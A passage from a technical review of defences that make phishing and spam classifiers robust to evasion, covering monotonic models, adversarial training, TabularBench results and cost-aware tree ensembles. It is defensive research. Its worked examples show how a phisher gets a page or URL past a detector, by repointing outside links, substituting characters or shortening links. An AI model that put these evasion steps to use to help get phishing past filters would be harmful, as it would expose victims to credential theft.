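- **Redundancy:** to get such a sample past the detector, an attacker must change cheap features from at least two different groups.
- **Small neighbourhood:** small changes to all the features at once can move the score by no more than a fixed amount.

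To train a model with these properties, a program adds one decision tree at a time. After each tree, a solver searches for a pair of inputs that breaks a property. If it finds one, the program adds a rule against that violation and adjusts the model, and the solver searches again. Once the solver proves that no such pair exists, the program adds the next tree. The process can fail to find a suitable model, and it is slow. Models for detecting spam accounts took a median of 29 hours to train, compared with one minute for ordinary boosted trees.

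Chen and colleagues' tests of the method on two kinds of Twitter spam are the closest published tests to phishing. One dataset has 40,000 accounts with 15 features each, and the other has 422,672 URLs with 25 features each. The table gives detection rates, with false-positive rates in brackets.

| Model | Spam accounts | Spam URLs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 87.0% (2.3%) | 99.0% (1.5%) |
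| Monotonic boosted trees | 86.7% (2.7%) | 99.4% (1.7%) |
| Linear model with non-negative weights | 70.1% (2.4%) | 93.2% (18.6%) |
| New method, high-confidence property | 86.1% (2.6%) | 97.6% (5.4%) |
| New method, all five properties | 81.6% (2.4%) | – |

The monotonicity constraints barely lowered the boosted trees' performance here, compared with a drop of 13 points for Incer and colleagues. This is probably mainly because Chen and colleagues constrained only six of the 15 account features and seven of the 25 URL features, and kept the rest without constraints. They chose directions that made sense for ordinary accounts as well as for attackers. For example, more followers can lower an account's spam score but never raise it, because followers cost money. They checked this against 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum, where prices rose with the number of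 followers.

The guarantee covers only the six constrained features, so a spammer can still change the others in either direction. Two of the six measure links relative to the number of tweets, and a spammer can lower these by posting harmless tweets without links, even though the constraint still holds mathematically.

Some of the other limits are loose. A score of 0.98 corresponds to a logistic z of about 3.9. The stability property for spam accounts allows one easy-to-manipulate feature to change z by up to 8, which is enough to lower that score to about 0.02. The small-neighbourhood property allows a change of 5. The high-confidence and redundancy properties offer more useful protection, but only for samples that score at least 0.98.

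The high-confidence property may suit phishing better than dropping every feature that attackers can easily change. On spam URLs, boosted trees without the four such features detected 79.9% of spam. The model with the high-confidence property kept those features and detected 97.6%, and changing any one of them could not make it pass a URL that it had classified as spam with high confidence. However, it raised more than three times as many false alarms as ordinary boosted trees, and its guarantee does not cover a phisher who changes two of these features at once.

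### How well phishing fits the assumption

No published study appears to have built a monotonic phishing detector and measured its performance. Apart from the Twitter experiments, *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) is the closest work. It tested neural networks with non-negative weights on spam, malware and images. The gap is surprising, because common software for boosted trees already supports the constraint. A developer would need the original pages, though, to replace the ratios in the usual phishing datasets with counts.

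Monotonicity constraints are worth trying because some of the most damaging edits in earlier tests, such as the hidden block that Yuan and colleagues inserted, only added content. A monotonic classifier using counts could rule out that attack.

But phishers can remove evidence much more easily than malware authors. Ransomware has to read and write files, so its author can't delete those operations without breaking it. A phishing page needs little more than a convincing appearance and a way to collect what the victim types. If the Northbank phisher points the sixteen outside links to the phishing domain instead, the count falls to zero and z drops from 0.7 to −0.5. The score is then 0.38 and the page passes, although it looks the same.

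Allagan and colleagues model phishing as the removal of suspicious features, so a guarantee that added content cannot lower the score would cover none of the edits in their search. Removing suspicious features also worked in the Chrome study. These results show that deletion is a practical option for phishers, though they don't show how a monotonic model would perform.

A phishing page that copies the real Northbank login page has the same password field, logo and text, so a monotonic detector that checks only for such content can't flag the copy without flagging the original. The detector needs features that compare the page with its address, such as whether the page displays a bank's name on a domain that the bank doesn't own.

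That kind of feature may also be harder to remove. A phisher can delete links that nobody clicks, but has to keep some sign of the brand so that the victim believes the page belongs to the bank. The phisher could still replace the bank's name with a picture of it or use look-alike letters, so the detector would have to recognise the brand as the victim sees it.

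## Adversarial training on URLs and page features

A monotonic classifier resists attacks that add content to a URL or page, but phishers can also delete or rewrite content. Adversarial training can protect against all of these edits because the model learns from perturbed samples. Unlike a monotonicity constraint, it usually provides no proof of robustness, so the developer has to measure the protection by attacking the trained model.

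### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the model's average loss small. The loss L measures how badly the model does on one sample. For a phishing page with score p it is usually −ln p, which is 0.12 for a score of 0.89 and 1.0 for a score of 0.37. Adversarial training replaces each sample's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

min over w of the average of [ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

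Here w is the model's weights, x is a sample's features, y is its true label, and Δ(x) is the set of perturbations δ the attacker may make. The attacker picks the δ that maximizes the loss, and the developer picks the weights that minimize this maximum loss. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) credit this min-max formulation to Madry and colleagues (2018) in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*.

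Finding the exact maximum is usually too slow for a neural network, so the training program runs an attack to approximate it:

1. Take a batch of labelled samples.
2. For each sample to be attacked, compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each feature.
3. Move the features in the direction that raises the loss, without exceeding the limit ε.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed samples with their true labels, usually together with the loss on unperturbed ones.
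5. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then repeat with the next batch.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does step 3 in one move, shifting every feature by the full ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes several smaller moves and brings the sample back within the limit whenever it exceeds it. Each extra move needs another gradient calculation, so training with PGD is slower.

For the Northbank page, let ε be 0.3. FGSM lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.3 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.3. The sizes of the seven weights add up to 8.8, so z falls by 0.3 × 8.8 = 2.64, from 2.1 to −0.54, and the score falls from 0.89 to 0.37. The phrase "branch opening hours" now has a value of 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on this altered copy moves the phrase's weight from −1.40 to −1.38. Training on the original page would not change that weight, because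 the phrase doesn't appear there.

However, no real page matches the perturbed copy. Six of the seven features are yes-or-no, and rounding them to valid values restores their original values. Only the fraction of outside links remains changed, and z stays at or above 1.65.

### Making the examples once or continually

A developer can instead make the perturbed copies once, before training. *Every Character Counts* (2025), for example, perturbs characters in 40% of its phishing training emails and adds the altered emails to the originals. This method works with any kind of model, including decision trees, which have no useful gradients. The copies can also be real edited URLs or pages, because the developer makes them only once.

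The disadvantage is that the copies stay the same while the model changes. Once the model has learned to catch them, it may have new weak points that none of them covers. Attacks generated during training can target the current model, but they have to be generated quickly. This usually means altering feature values directly, which risks training on samples that could never exist.

### Four choices

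**Attack strength.** A weak attack teaches the model little, while a very strong one can turn phishing samples into copies of legitimate ones that are still labelled phishing. *Every Character Counts* sets a limit of 20% in training and 10% in testing, so the model trains on harder examples than it is tested on. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) does the reverse, training with a limit of 4/255, or about 0.016, and testing with a limit of 0.5. The two limits may not measure distance in the same way, but even if all 63 features of the paper's phishing dataset moved by 4/255, the Euclidean distance would be only 0.12.

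**Share of perturbed samples.** Rajhans and Khawarey perturb 20% of each batch. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) instead adds half the loss on perturbed messages to the ordinary loss. A larger share or weight emphasizes robustness more but may reduce performance on clean samples.

If only the phishing samples contain odd spellings, the model can learn to associate odd spelling with phishing and flag legitimate messages that have typos. The same pipeline therefore adds character noise to about a twelfth of the legitimate messages as well as a quarter of the phishing ones. Unlike adding random noise, training against an attack that pushes legitimate samples towards phishing could reduce detection for little benefit, because banks don't try to make their pages look fraudulent.

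Enforcing domain constraints during adversarial training keeps the samples realistic but slows down the attack that generates them. In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues left the constraints out, found that robustness still improved, and concluded that unconstrained examples are sufficient. They compared their adversarially trained models only with ordinarily trained ones, so their results can't show whether constrained examples would have worked better.

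### Netflix, Wish and the brands left out

Sabir and colleagues tested one-off adversarial training on raw URLs in 2020. They began with 27,467 legitimate URLs from the 100 sites that phishers imitate most, such as Netflix and PayPal, and wrote a program that imitated them by changing single characters, adding related words (`netflix-hd`), editing the path, or replacing endings such as `.com`. The program kept an imitation only if its domain was available to register and the URL either contained the brand's name or differed from the original by less than 10% of its length. The median price to register one of these domains was $11.99 a year.

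About two-thirds of these URLs got past the average detector. Changes to single characters were the most effective, with a median success rate of 97% across the 41 detectors.

Sabir and colleagues then labelled the imitations as phishing, added them to their 193,386 training URLs, and retrained 36 of the detectors. They tested the results on 30,000 imitations of less popular targets, such as Alibaba and the Australian retailer JB Hi-Fi. Attack success fell for 31 of the 36 detectors, but by only 5.71% on average, from about 85% to just under 80%. It rose for the other five, in one case by almost 15%. Accuracy on ordinary URLs changed by less than 1% for nearly all the detectors.

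They attribute this to the added imitations covering only popular brands. As evidence, they compare Netflix with Wish, a less popular target, on three of the more resistant detectors. Imitations of Wish succeeded more than 94% of the time against all three. Imitations of Netflix succeeded less than 5% of the time against two of them, the neural network URLNet and an XGBoost model that uses short character sequences. The third, a neural network called eXpose, missed imitations of both brands.

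These three detectors appear to be the versions from before retraining. If so, the comparison shows that ordinary training data already favoured popular brands, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't test it directly. A direct test would run the retrained detectors on new imitations of Netflix. Adversarial training might do much better on that test, since the published one measures only how well it works on brands missing from the added examples.

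URLNet may catch imitations of Netflix partly because it treats the brand's name as a sign of phishing. When Sabir and colleagues tested the detectors on 400 genuine URLs from popular targets, eXpose flagged half of them as phishing and URLNet flagged a fifth. All the detectors flagged the real `netflix.com/login`.

Adding thousands more Netflix imitations, all labelled phishing, could make this worse. Average accuracy would hardly show it, because genuine pages from a few brands make up a small part of the data. A developer who adds imitations of a brand should also add genuine URLs from that brand and measure false positives on them separately.

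### TabularBench and its attack

Sabir and colleagues generated their URLs without consulting any detector, whereas Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, used an attack that adapts to each model. Their benchmark covers five tasks, including phishing detection on the Hannousse and Yahiouche dataset of 11,430 URLs, half of them phishing and half legitimate. They changed the feature values directly but enforced the dataset's domain constraints.

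The attack is the Constrained Adaptive Attack, from the paper of the same name by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024). The first of its two stages is a fast gradient attack, run once from the original sample and once from a random point nearby. It takes large steps at first and halves them when progress stalls. After each step, it repairs any feature whose value must equal a combination of others.

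Samples that survive go on to a slower genetic search, which needs only the model's score. It runs for 100 generations, produces 100 altered samples in each, and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and satisfy the constraints. If the final sample breaks a constraint, the attack counts as a failure.

A detector's measured robustness can depend on the attack used to test it. TabTransformer, a neural network, caught 93.6% of unperturbed phishing URLs after ordinary training. An older gradient attack reduced this to 91.9%, the new gradient attack to 10.9%, and the full two-stage attack to 8.9%. Someone who used only the older attack would have thought the network needed no defence. Results can also differ between papers for an attack of the same name. The 2023 paper reports a detection rate of 21.8% under the older attack for a TabTransformer that also caught 93.6% of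 unperturbed phishing URLs.

Testing only with gradient attacks is particularly misleading after adversarial training, because the model has been trained against that kind of attack. In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues found that three adversarially trained networks still caught about 80% of phishing URLs under gradient attacks, but only 56% to 70% under the genetic search.

The table gives the TabularBench results for five neural-network designs. Each pair shows ordinary training first and adversarial training second.

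| Network | Detection rate, unperturbed | Robust detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% → 93.9% | 8.9% → 56.7% | 6% → 8% |
| RLN | 94.4% → 95.2% | 10.8% → 56.2% | 6% → 9% |
| VIME | 92.5% → 93.4% | 49.5% → 69.8% | 7% → 8% |
| STG | 93.3% → 94.3% | 58.0% → 90.0% | 9% → 22% |
| TabNet | 93.4% → 99.5% | 11.0% → 91.8% | 5% → 59% |

### Robustness from flagging everything

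The last column shows that adversarial training did not improve everything, despite the gains in the first two columns, which are largest for TabNet. Simonetto and colleagues call the first two measures accuracy, but they calculate them on phishing samples alone, so false alarms don't affect them. Adversarially trained TabNet flags about 59% of legitimate URLs, and its overall accuracy is 70%, down from 94.6%. The false-positive rates above are calculated from the overall accuracy and detection rates in the benchmark's appendix.

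The appendix also gives precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. TabNet's precision fell from 95% to 63%, and its coefficient fell from 0.89 to 0.50. STG's coefficient fell from 0.84 to 0.73. The coefficients of the other three networks fell by less than 0.03.

TabNet's false alarms after adversarial training are partly due to its threshold. It still scores a random phishing URL above a random legitimate one 94.7% of the time, down from 98.6% before adversarial training. Raising the threshold would remove many false alarms but would also let more perturbed phishing URLs through. The benchmark doesn't compare the networks at equal false-positive rates, so it doesn't show how much of the apparent gain would remain.

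The gains for TabTransformer, RLN and VIME are more convincing. Their robust detection rates rose by 20 to 48 percentage points, while their false-positive rates rose by one to three. A slightly lower threshold alone seems unlikely to explain TabTransformer's rise from 9% to 57%. The attack still got more than four in ten phishing URLs past TabTransformer and RLN.

Simonetto and colleagues also report that adversarial training strengthens the correlation between ordinary and robust performance, from 0.19 to 0.70 on the phishing data. But both measures exclude legitimate URLs, so a model that flags more URLs of every kind scores higher on both, which could account for part of the correlation.

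### Synthetic samples and larger budgets

TabularBench also tests whether training on artificial samples helps. Five generators, programs that learn to imitate a dataset, each produced about 1.14 million samples. A simpler method, CutMix, builds a new sample by taking half its features from each of two real samples with the same label. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and artificial samples, and the training program attacked half of each kind.

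The results depended heavily on the combination of model and sample source. Adversarial training with samples from the generator GOGGLE raised RLN's robust detection rate from 56% to 66%, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 9%. CTGAN samples raised TabTransformer's robust detection rate from 57% to 66%, and its false-positive rate rose from 8% to 10%. CutMix lowered TabTransformer's robust detection rate to 40%. After adversarial training with TableGAN samples, TabNet caught less than 1% of phishing URLs, even unperturbed ones.

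CTGAN helped TabNet mainly by reducing false alarms. The false-positive rate after adversarial training fell from 59% to about 20%, while the robust detection rate hardly changed, at 90%. A 20% false-positive rate is still far too high for a browser, but this detector is much better than the one that looked best in the first comparison.

The highest robust detection rate among all 70 phishing models is 95.2%, from a TabNet trained with synthetic samples but without adversarial training. That model also flags about 77% of legitimate URLs, which a ranking by robust detection rate alone would not show.

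Simonetto and colleagues then gave the attacker more resources, raising the number of gradient steps from 10 to as many as 100 and the number of search generations from 100 to as many as 1,000. The best models with both adversarial training and synthetic samples held up well against these longer attacks. Allowing larger changes reduced detection more. At a distance of 5, ten times the usual limit, TabNet's robust detection rate fell to 0% with adversarial training alone but stayed above 40% with synthetic samples as well.

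### The Robustness Index

Rajhans and Khawarey summarise a model's robustness at many attack strengths in one number, the Robustness Index. They attack the model at ten values of ε between 0 and 0.3, measure its accuracy at each, and take the average over the range. Their ordinary phishing model had 91% accuracy with no attack and about 30% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. A straight line between those points would give an average of 0.605, close to the 0.61 they report.

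Researchers trained a small neural network on about 11,000 phishing and legitimate samples, then trained another version using FGSM to perturb 20% of each batch at ε = 0.05.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Robustness Index, FGSM | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Robustness Index, PGD | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 9%, but these figures show increases of 0.10 and 0.15. The size of the second increase is uncertain because another table in the paper gives the ordinary model's PGD index as 0.76.

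The PGD results are suspicious. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM when it has the same limit and enough steps, but here it does less. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the repeated projection back inside the limit. A simpler explanation is that their PGD attack takes ten steps of 0.01 from the original sample, so it can move each feature by at most 0.1, even when the limit ε is larger. The PGD index therefore overstates robustness for any ε above 0.1, which is two-thirds of the range.

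The FGSM gain is better evidence, though it comes from testing the model with the same attack used to train it. A stronger attack, like the search in TabularBench, might find weaknesses that FGSM's single step misses. The index also averages over phishing and legitimate samples, so the two-point loss in ordinary accuracy could have come from missed phishing or from false alarms.

### Small steps between whole values

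Gradient attacks move features by small amounts, but many phishing features have only a few possible values, like the three-valued ones in the UCI collection that Allagan and colleagues used. Rajhans and Khawarey standardise their features, which divides each by its standard deviation. The standard deviation of a feature that runs from −1 to +1 can't exceed 1, so neighbouring values are still at least 1 apart after this division. A perturbation of 0.05 or even 0.3 is too small to change one value into another.

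On three-valued features, a test that stops at ε = 0.3 would therefore never change a feature to a different valid value. Dyrmishi and colleagues list rounding, clipping and projection as ways to return a perturbed sample to valid values. Here rounding would restore the original values, as it did for six of the seven Northbank features.

It is unclear how much this affects the Robustness Index results. The paper describes 30 features, the same number as the UCI collection, but it names features such as the number of dashes in a URL and the percentage of resources from other domains. A percentage can change gradually, but a dash count changes only in whole numbers, so adding one dash fits within 0.3 only if the count's standard deviation is more than about 3.3.

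TabularBench may have a similar limitation. If its features run from 0 to 1, switching a yes-or-no feature moves the sample a distance of 1, twice the usual limit of 0.5. Within that limit, the attack could alter lengths and counts but not, for example, whether a brand's name appears in the domain. At a distance of 5, it could switch up to 25 such features, which might help explain why robustness fell so sharply. The 0.5 limit can also allow large changes. If the longest URL had 1,000 characters, a move of 0.5 would change the length by about 500. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that distance in a table measures only numerical closeness, not whether a change preserves the sample's meaning.

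Training on impossible in-between values could still help a little, because it discourages the score from changing steeply near real samples. But a network's score can stay steady between −1 and −0.7 and then drop sharply before 0, and an attack limited to 0.3 would never reach the drop.

Exhaustive search is a practical alternative when features have so few values. With 30 three-valued features, there are at most 60 ways to change one feature and 1,740 ways to change two. A program can check all of these for each phishing sample and train on the ones that evade the model. Allagan and colleagues measured a median evasion cost of two units, so this search would include many of the lowest-cost evasions. It could also account for the cost of each change to the phisher.

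### Why the results differ so much

The three main studies differ in what they trained on and in what they tested.

| Study | Perturbations in training | Perturbations in testing | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabir and colleagues | Imitations of popular brands' URLs, made once | Imitations of less popular brands' URLs | Average attack success: about 85% → 80% |
| Simonetto and colleagues | Attacks on the features during training | Gradient and search attacks up to a distance of 0.5 | TabTransformer's robust detection rate: 9% → 57% |
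| Rajhans and Khawarey | One-step attacks at ε = 0.05 | One-step attacks up to ε = 0.3 | Average accuracy: 0.61 → 0.71 |

How closely the test matched the training is a likelier explanation for this pattern than attack strength. Adversarial training helped least against the URLs from Sabir and colleagues, even though a fixed program generated them without using any detector's output. It helped much more against the attack in TabularBench, which adapts to each model. TabularBench drew its training and test URLs from the same collection and perturbed the same features in both, whereas Sabir and colleagues changed the brands between training and test, and most of the protection didn't carry over.

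Detection rates also depend on which URLs are altered. *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (2026) reports detection rates of at least 98.7% under five kinds of scripted URL changes, including character substitution, whereas Sabir and colleagues found character changes almost impossible to stop. Neither study's program responds to the detector, but the newer study alters URLs from its own test set, where a phishing URL may keep other suspicious features after the edit. Sabir and colleagues change a brand's genuine URL as little as possible, so the result has few features that mark it as phishing.

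An edit that takes a phisher little effort can also change many of the features a model uses. Yuan and colleagues estimate that shortening a link changes more than half of the *SpacePhish* features. If many of those are yes-or-no features, the shortened URL lies far outside the distance of 0.5 that TabularBench tests. Raising the limit in training enough to include such URLs would also let in a vast number of impossible samples, and could push the model towards flagging everything. A developer worried about link shorteners would do better to shorten some real phishing URLs, extract their features again and train on those, along with legitimate URLs shortened with the same service.

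## Training decision-tree ensembles against costed changes

Many phishing detectors are random forests or boosted trees, and gradient-based adversarial training doesn't work on them. Each split in a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the page left or right. A small change to a feature usually leaves the page on the same side of every threshold, so the score doesn't change and the gradient is zero. A change that crosses a threshold can make the score jump.

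This can mislead testers too. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) extended their neural-network study to tree ensembles and attacked an XGBoost phishing detector in several ways. One attack estimated a gradient by making small changes to the features, and the detector's accuracy, averaged over a range of attack strengths, stayed at 98%. Another tried random changes and kept those that hurt the detector, which lowered average accuracy to 36%.

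Developers can attack a finished ensemble, add the altered samples to the training data and retrain. But the most thorough attack, which represents the trees as a mathematical program and solves for the smallest change that evades them, can take up to an hour per sample. The main alternative is to account for the attacker's possible changes when choosing each split during training.

### Limits for each feature and direction

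Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, bring the attacker's costs into that choice. The developer rates the cost of raising each feature, and separately of lowering it, as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating has a limit, and cheaper changes get wider limits. If a feature has the value x, the attacker can move it anywhere in the interval

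[x − l, x + h]

where l is the limit for lowering it and h the limit for raising it. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.1 is a tenth of its range. A monotonic classifier, by contrast, assumes that attackers can raise a feature freely and can't lower it at all.

The ratings reflect how much money a change would require, how much function it would remove or how much suspicion it would add. For phishing, a developer could start from the cost schedule of Allagan and colleagues. The limits can also differ between samples, for example to keep legitimate pages unchanged.

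An ordinary training program tries every threshold on every feature and keeps the one that best separates the classes. The cost-aware version scores each threshold as follows:

1. Find the samples whose intervals reach across the threshold.
2. Leave all other samples on their own side.
3. Take the samples that could cross one at a time, and put each on whichever side makes the split worse.
4. Score the split with the samples in those positions.

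The program then picks the threshold with the best worst-case score. Step 3 is a shortcut that can miss the worst arrangement, because if 20 samples could cross the threshold, the program makes only 20 decisions to choose among more than a million arrangements. On four standard datasets, it found a more damaging arrangement than an earlier shortcut did in 93% of cases on average.

### A worked split

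Suppose a training algorithm is selecting a tree's threshold for the fraction of a page's links that lead to other domains. Three legitimate pages have values of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50, and three phishing pages have values of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The developer assumes that phishers can lower the fraction by up to 0.25 and raise it by up to 0.05, and that the values for legitimate pages don't change.

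Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, so it is 0 for a group with one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two classes. A split's impurity is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their size. Before any split, the six pages have an impurity of 0.5.

| Threshold | Impurity without an attack | Phishing pages that could cross | Worst-case impurity |
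|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.40 | None | 0.40 |
| 0.325 | 0.25 | None | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 and 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.825 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training picks a threshold of 0.55, which separates the classes perfectly. To score that threshold under attack, the program starts with the three legitimate pages on the left and the 0.90 page on the right. It then puts each remaining page on the side that gives the higher impurity. The 0.60 page goes left because that gives an impurity of 0.30, compared with 0 on the right. The 0.75 page also goes left, which gives 0.40 compared with 0.25 on the right.

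Robust training puts the split at 0.325. The phisher can lower the 0.60 page only to 0.35, so all three phishing pages stay on the phishing side, but the legitimate page at 0.50 is now there too. The robust split classifies five of the six pages correctly with or without an attack, while the ordinary split classifies all six correctly without an attack and four with one.

The assumed limit of 0.25 is too small for this feature, because the Northbank phisher lowered the same fraction by 0.6 in minutes by adding hidden links. With a limit of 0.6, the worst-case impurity is 0.5 at every threshold, so no split on this feature helps and the program would try another feature. Robust training with wide limits can therefore have much the same effect as dropping a feature, but the decision whether to use the feature is separate for each split.

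### What the method achieved on Twitter spam

Chen and colleagues tested the method on links posted on Twitter, where spammers were spreading malware, scams and phishing. They used the spam URLs from the tests of verified properties, with 30% set aside for testing. Many features describe a link's chain of redirects and the servers it passes through.

The cost ratings depend on the direction of the change. Lowering an account's tweet count has a negligible cost for spammers, but raising it has a medium cost because very active accounts look suspicious. Lowering the average number of domains that share a landing page's server has a high cost because the spammer would have to rent more bulletproof hosting, which tolerates criminal content.

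The researchers trained 19 boosted-tree models with different limits and compared them with ordinary boosted trees and an earlier robust method that lets every feature move equally far in both directions. The solver then found the lowest-cost evasion for each attacked sample, where cost is the weighted sum of the feature changes. The table gives average costs under two lists of weights. Both lists assign 1 to negligible-cost changes and 2 to low-cost ones. List A assigns 4 to medium-cost changes and forbids high-cost ones, while list B assigns 3 to both.

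| Model | Limits (negligible / low / medium / high) | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Detection at 1% false positives | Attack cost, list A | Attack cost, list B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 99.4% | 0.9% | 99.7% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Uniform | 0.03 for all | 96.6% | 5.5% | 81.8% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Uniform | 0.05 for all | 94.5% | 7.3% | 79.1% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| Cost-aware M1 | 0.08 / 0.04 / 0.02 / 0 | 98.2% | 2.1% | 96.1% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
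| Cost-aware M2 | 0.12 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 79.5% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| Cost-aware M6 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 91.6% | 0.104 | 0.090 |

The paper's main result is that M2 raised the attack cost by a factor of 10.6, from 0.010 to 0.106. Under the costs in list A, that is like having to move one negligible-cost feature by 11% of its range instead of 1%. The relative gain is large, but an attacker may still find the change easy to make.

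M6 looks like the better choice, since it costs almost as much to evade as M2 and raises fewer false alarms. It also does better than the uniform model with a limit of 0.03 on every measure in the table. However, the uniform model with a limit of 0.05 was more expensive to evade than any of the 19 cost-aware models under all four price lists in the study. Its drawback is a false-positive rate of 7.3%. Training with costs mainly reduced the false alarms that came with a given amount of robustness.

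Even M6 had three times the false-positive rate of the ordinary model. If its threshold were raised to bring that rate down to 1%, M6 would detect 91.6% of unaltered spam and would be easier to evade, because attackers wouldn't have to lower the score as far. A comparison at equal false-positive rates would therefore show a smaller gain. The ordinary model also had 30 trees with up to 8 levels, while the others had 150 trees with up to 24, so training may not account for the whole difference.

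Chen and colleagues also tested the training method with uniform limits on four standard datasets. On average, evading their boosted trees took changes 2.78 times as large as evading ordinary ones, and evading their random forests took changes 3.52 times as large. One of those forests was robust mainly because it rarely predicted the smaller class. It had 92% accuracy on a test set where 90% of the samples belonged to the larger class.

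### Counting what the attacker stands to gain

Separate limits for each feature don't capture the total cost of an attack. If ten features each have a limit of 0.1, an attacker who moves all ten by 0.1 is within the limits, just like one who moves only a single feature. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) instead adds up the costs of all the changes and gives the attacker a total budget.

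They also let the budget depend on what the attacker stands to gain. The attacker's utility is the gain from a successful attack minus its cost, and the attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least some margin τ. For a sample x with gain g(x), the most the attacker will spend is therefore

ε(x) = g(x) − τ

A phisher who wants at least $100 in profit can spend up to $400 changing a page expected to bring in $500, but has no reason to disguise one expected to bring in $80. Adversarial training therefore uses larger perturbations on more valuable samples. Applying this to phishing would take some care, because a phisher can spread the cost of an edit by reusing it on many pages.

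Kireev and colleagues tested their defences on card payments and home loans. When the defender assumed a fixed budget for every sample, attackers made substantial profits only by spending more than that budget. But fixed-budget training gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers on the loan data, and with some settings it raised their profits. Training with gain-based budgets protected against both kinds of attacker. On the loan data, one model trained this way cut the attack's success rate by 40% without losing accuracy.

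The baseline for each defence was a simpler one that blanks out every feature the attacker can change. Blanking out these features lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on card payments and from 68.0% to 55.6% on loans. On a third dataset, of Twitter bots, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a more sophisticated defence had almost no room to improve on the baseline. A developer of phishing detectors should make the same comparison before training a robust ensemble.

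The training method needs gradients, so Kireev and colleagues attacked boosted trees but could defend only neural networks. A year later, in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) noted that no published algorithm could train trees against a limit on total cost. To work around this, they first adversarially train a neural network whose first layer turns each feature value into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They then train the trees on the learned embeddings instead of the original values.

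Transferring the embeddings directly did little to improve robustness, so the method also merges some of them. If two values share an embedding, the trees can't tell them apart, and an attacker gains nothing by swapping one for the other. The 2023 paper reports significantly better robustness than earlier methods.

### Robust trees on phishing data

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained trees with robust splits on phishing data, with or without costed changes. In the closest work, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) used a dataset of 10,000 samples with 48 features. They ran the random-change attack on training samples, added altered copies equal to a quarter of the training set, and retrained ordinary tree ensembles on the result.

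XGBoost's average accuracy under the same attack rose from 37% to 76%, and its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The random forest's average accuracy under attack fell from 77% to 72%. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that the training attack was too strong for a model that was already fairly robust.

The XGBoost result may be weak evidence about real phishing. The attack ignored domain constraints and limited changes to 0.3 standard deviations, as in the neural-network tests. Changes that small cannot move the two- and three-valued features that the paper describes from one valid value to another, but they can cross a tree's threshold that lies very close to a valid value. Retraining may therefore have partly fixed a weakness that no real page could exploit.

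Research on robust splits has continued on other kinds of data. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared several methods on six datasets, including card fraud and malware prediction. On the fraud data, tiny changes cut an ordinary random forest's accuracy from 77% to 10%. A forest trained with Groot, a robust splitting method, fell only from 77% to 76%, but took 2.5 seconds to train instead of 0.3. All the methods used uniform limits on the changes. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the larger class, and they don't report false-positive rates.

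Robust splitting is quick enough to try on phishing features. A useful test would compare the minimal evasion cost of robust and ordinary trees at the same false-positive rate.

### When the costs are wrong

In the worked split, if the developer had rated the fraction of outside links as impossible to lower, training would have chosen the threshold of 0.55. A phisher who could lower the fraction by 0.25 would then get two of the three phishing pages past that threshold. If the developer instead assumed a limit of 0.25 when phishers couldn't lower the fraction at all, the threshold of 0.325 would raise a false alarm without catching any more phishing pages.

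The Twitter results show how much such a mistake can matter. M1 was trained on the assumption that attackers can't make high-cost changes. Its attack cost was 0.099 when the test also forbade those changes, but 0.051 when the test allowed them at a cost of 3. List B also lowers the cost of medium-cost changes, but that alone could have reduced the attack cost only to about 0.074. M6 was trained to allow for small high-cost changes, and its attack cost fell only from 0.104 to 0.090. Its false-positive rate was 2.7%, compared with 2.1% for M1, which seems reasonable in exchange for protection against a wrong rating.

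A phisher who broke into an old website would make the ratings for domain age and traffic wrong at the same time. A test that forbids changes to those features would miss this problem.

Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that resists attackers with low costs also resists attackers with higher ones. But setting every cost low means training against larger changes, which usually causes more false alarms and doesn't always add robustness. On Twitter, the cost-aware model with the widest limits in M1's group had a false-positive rate of 9.6% and an attack cost of only 0.034.

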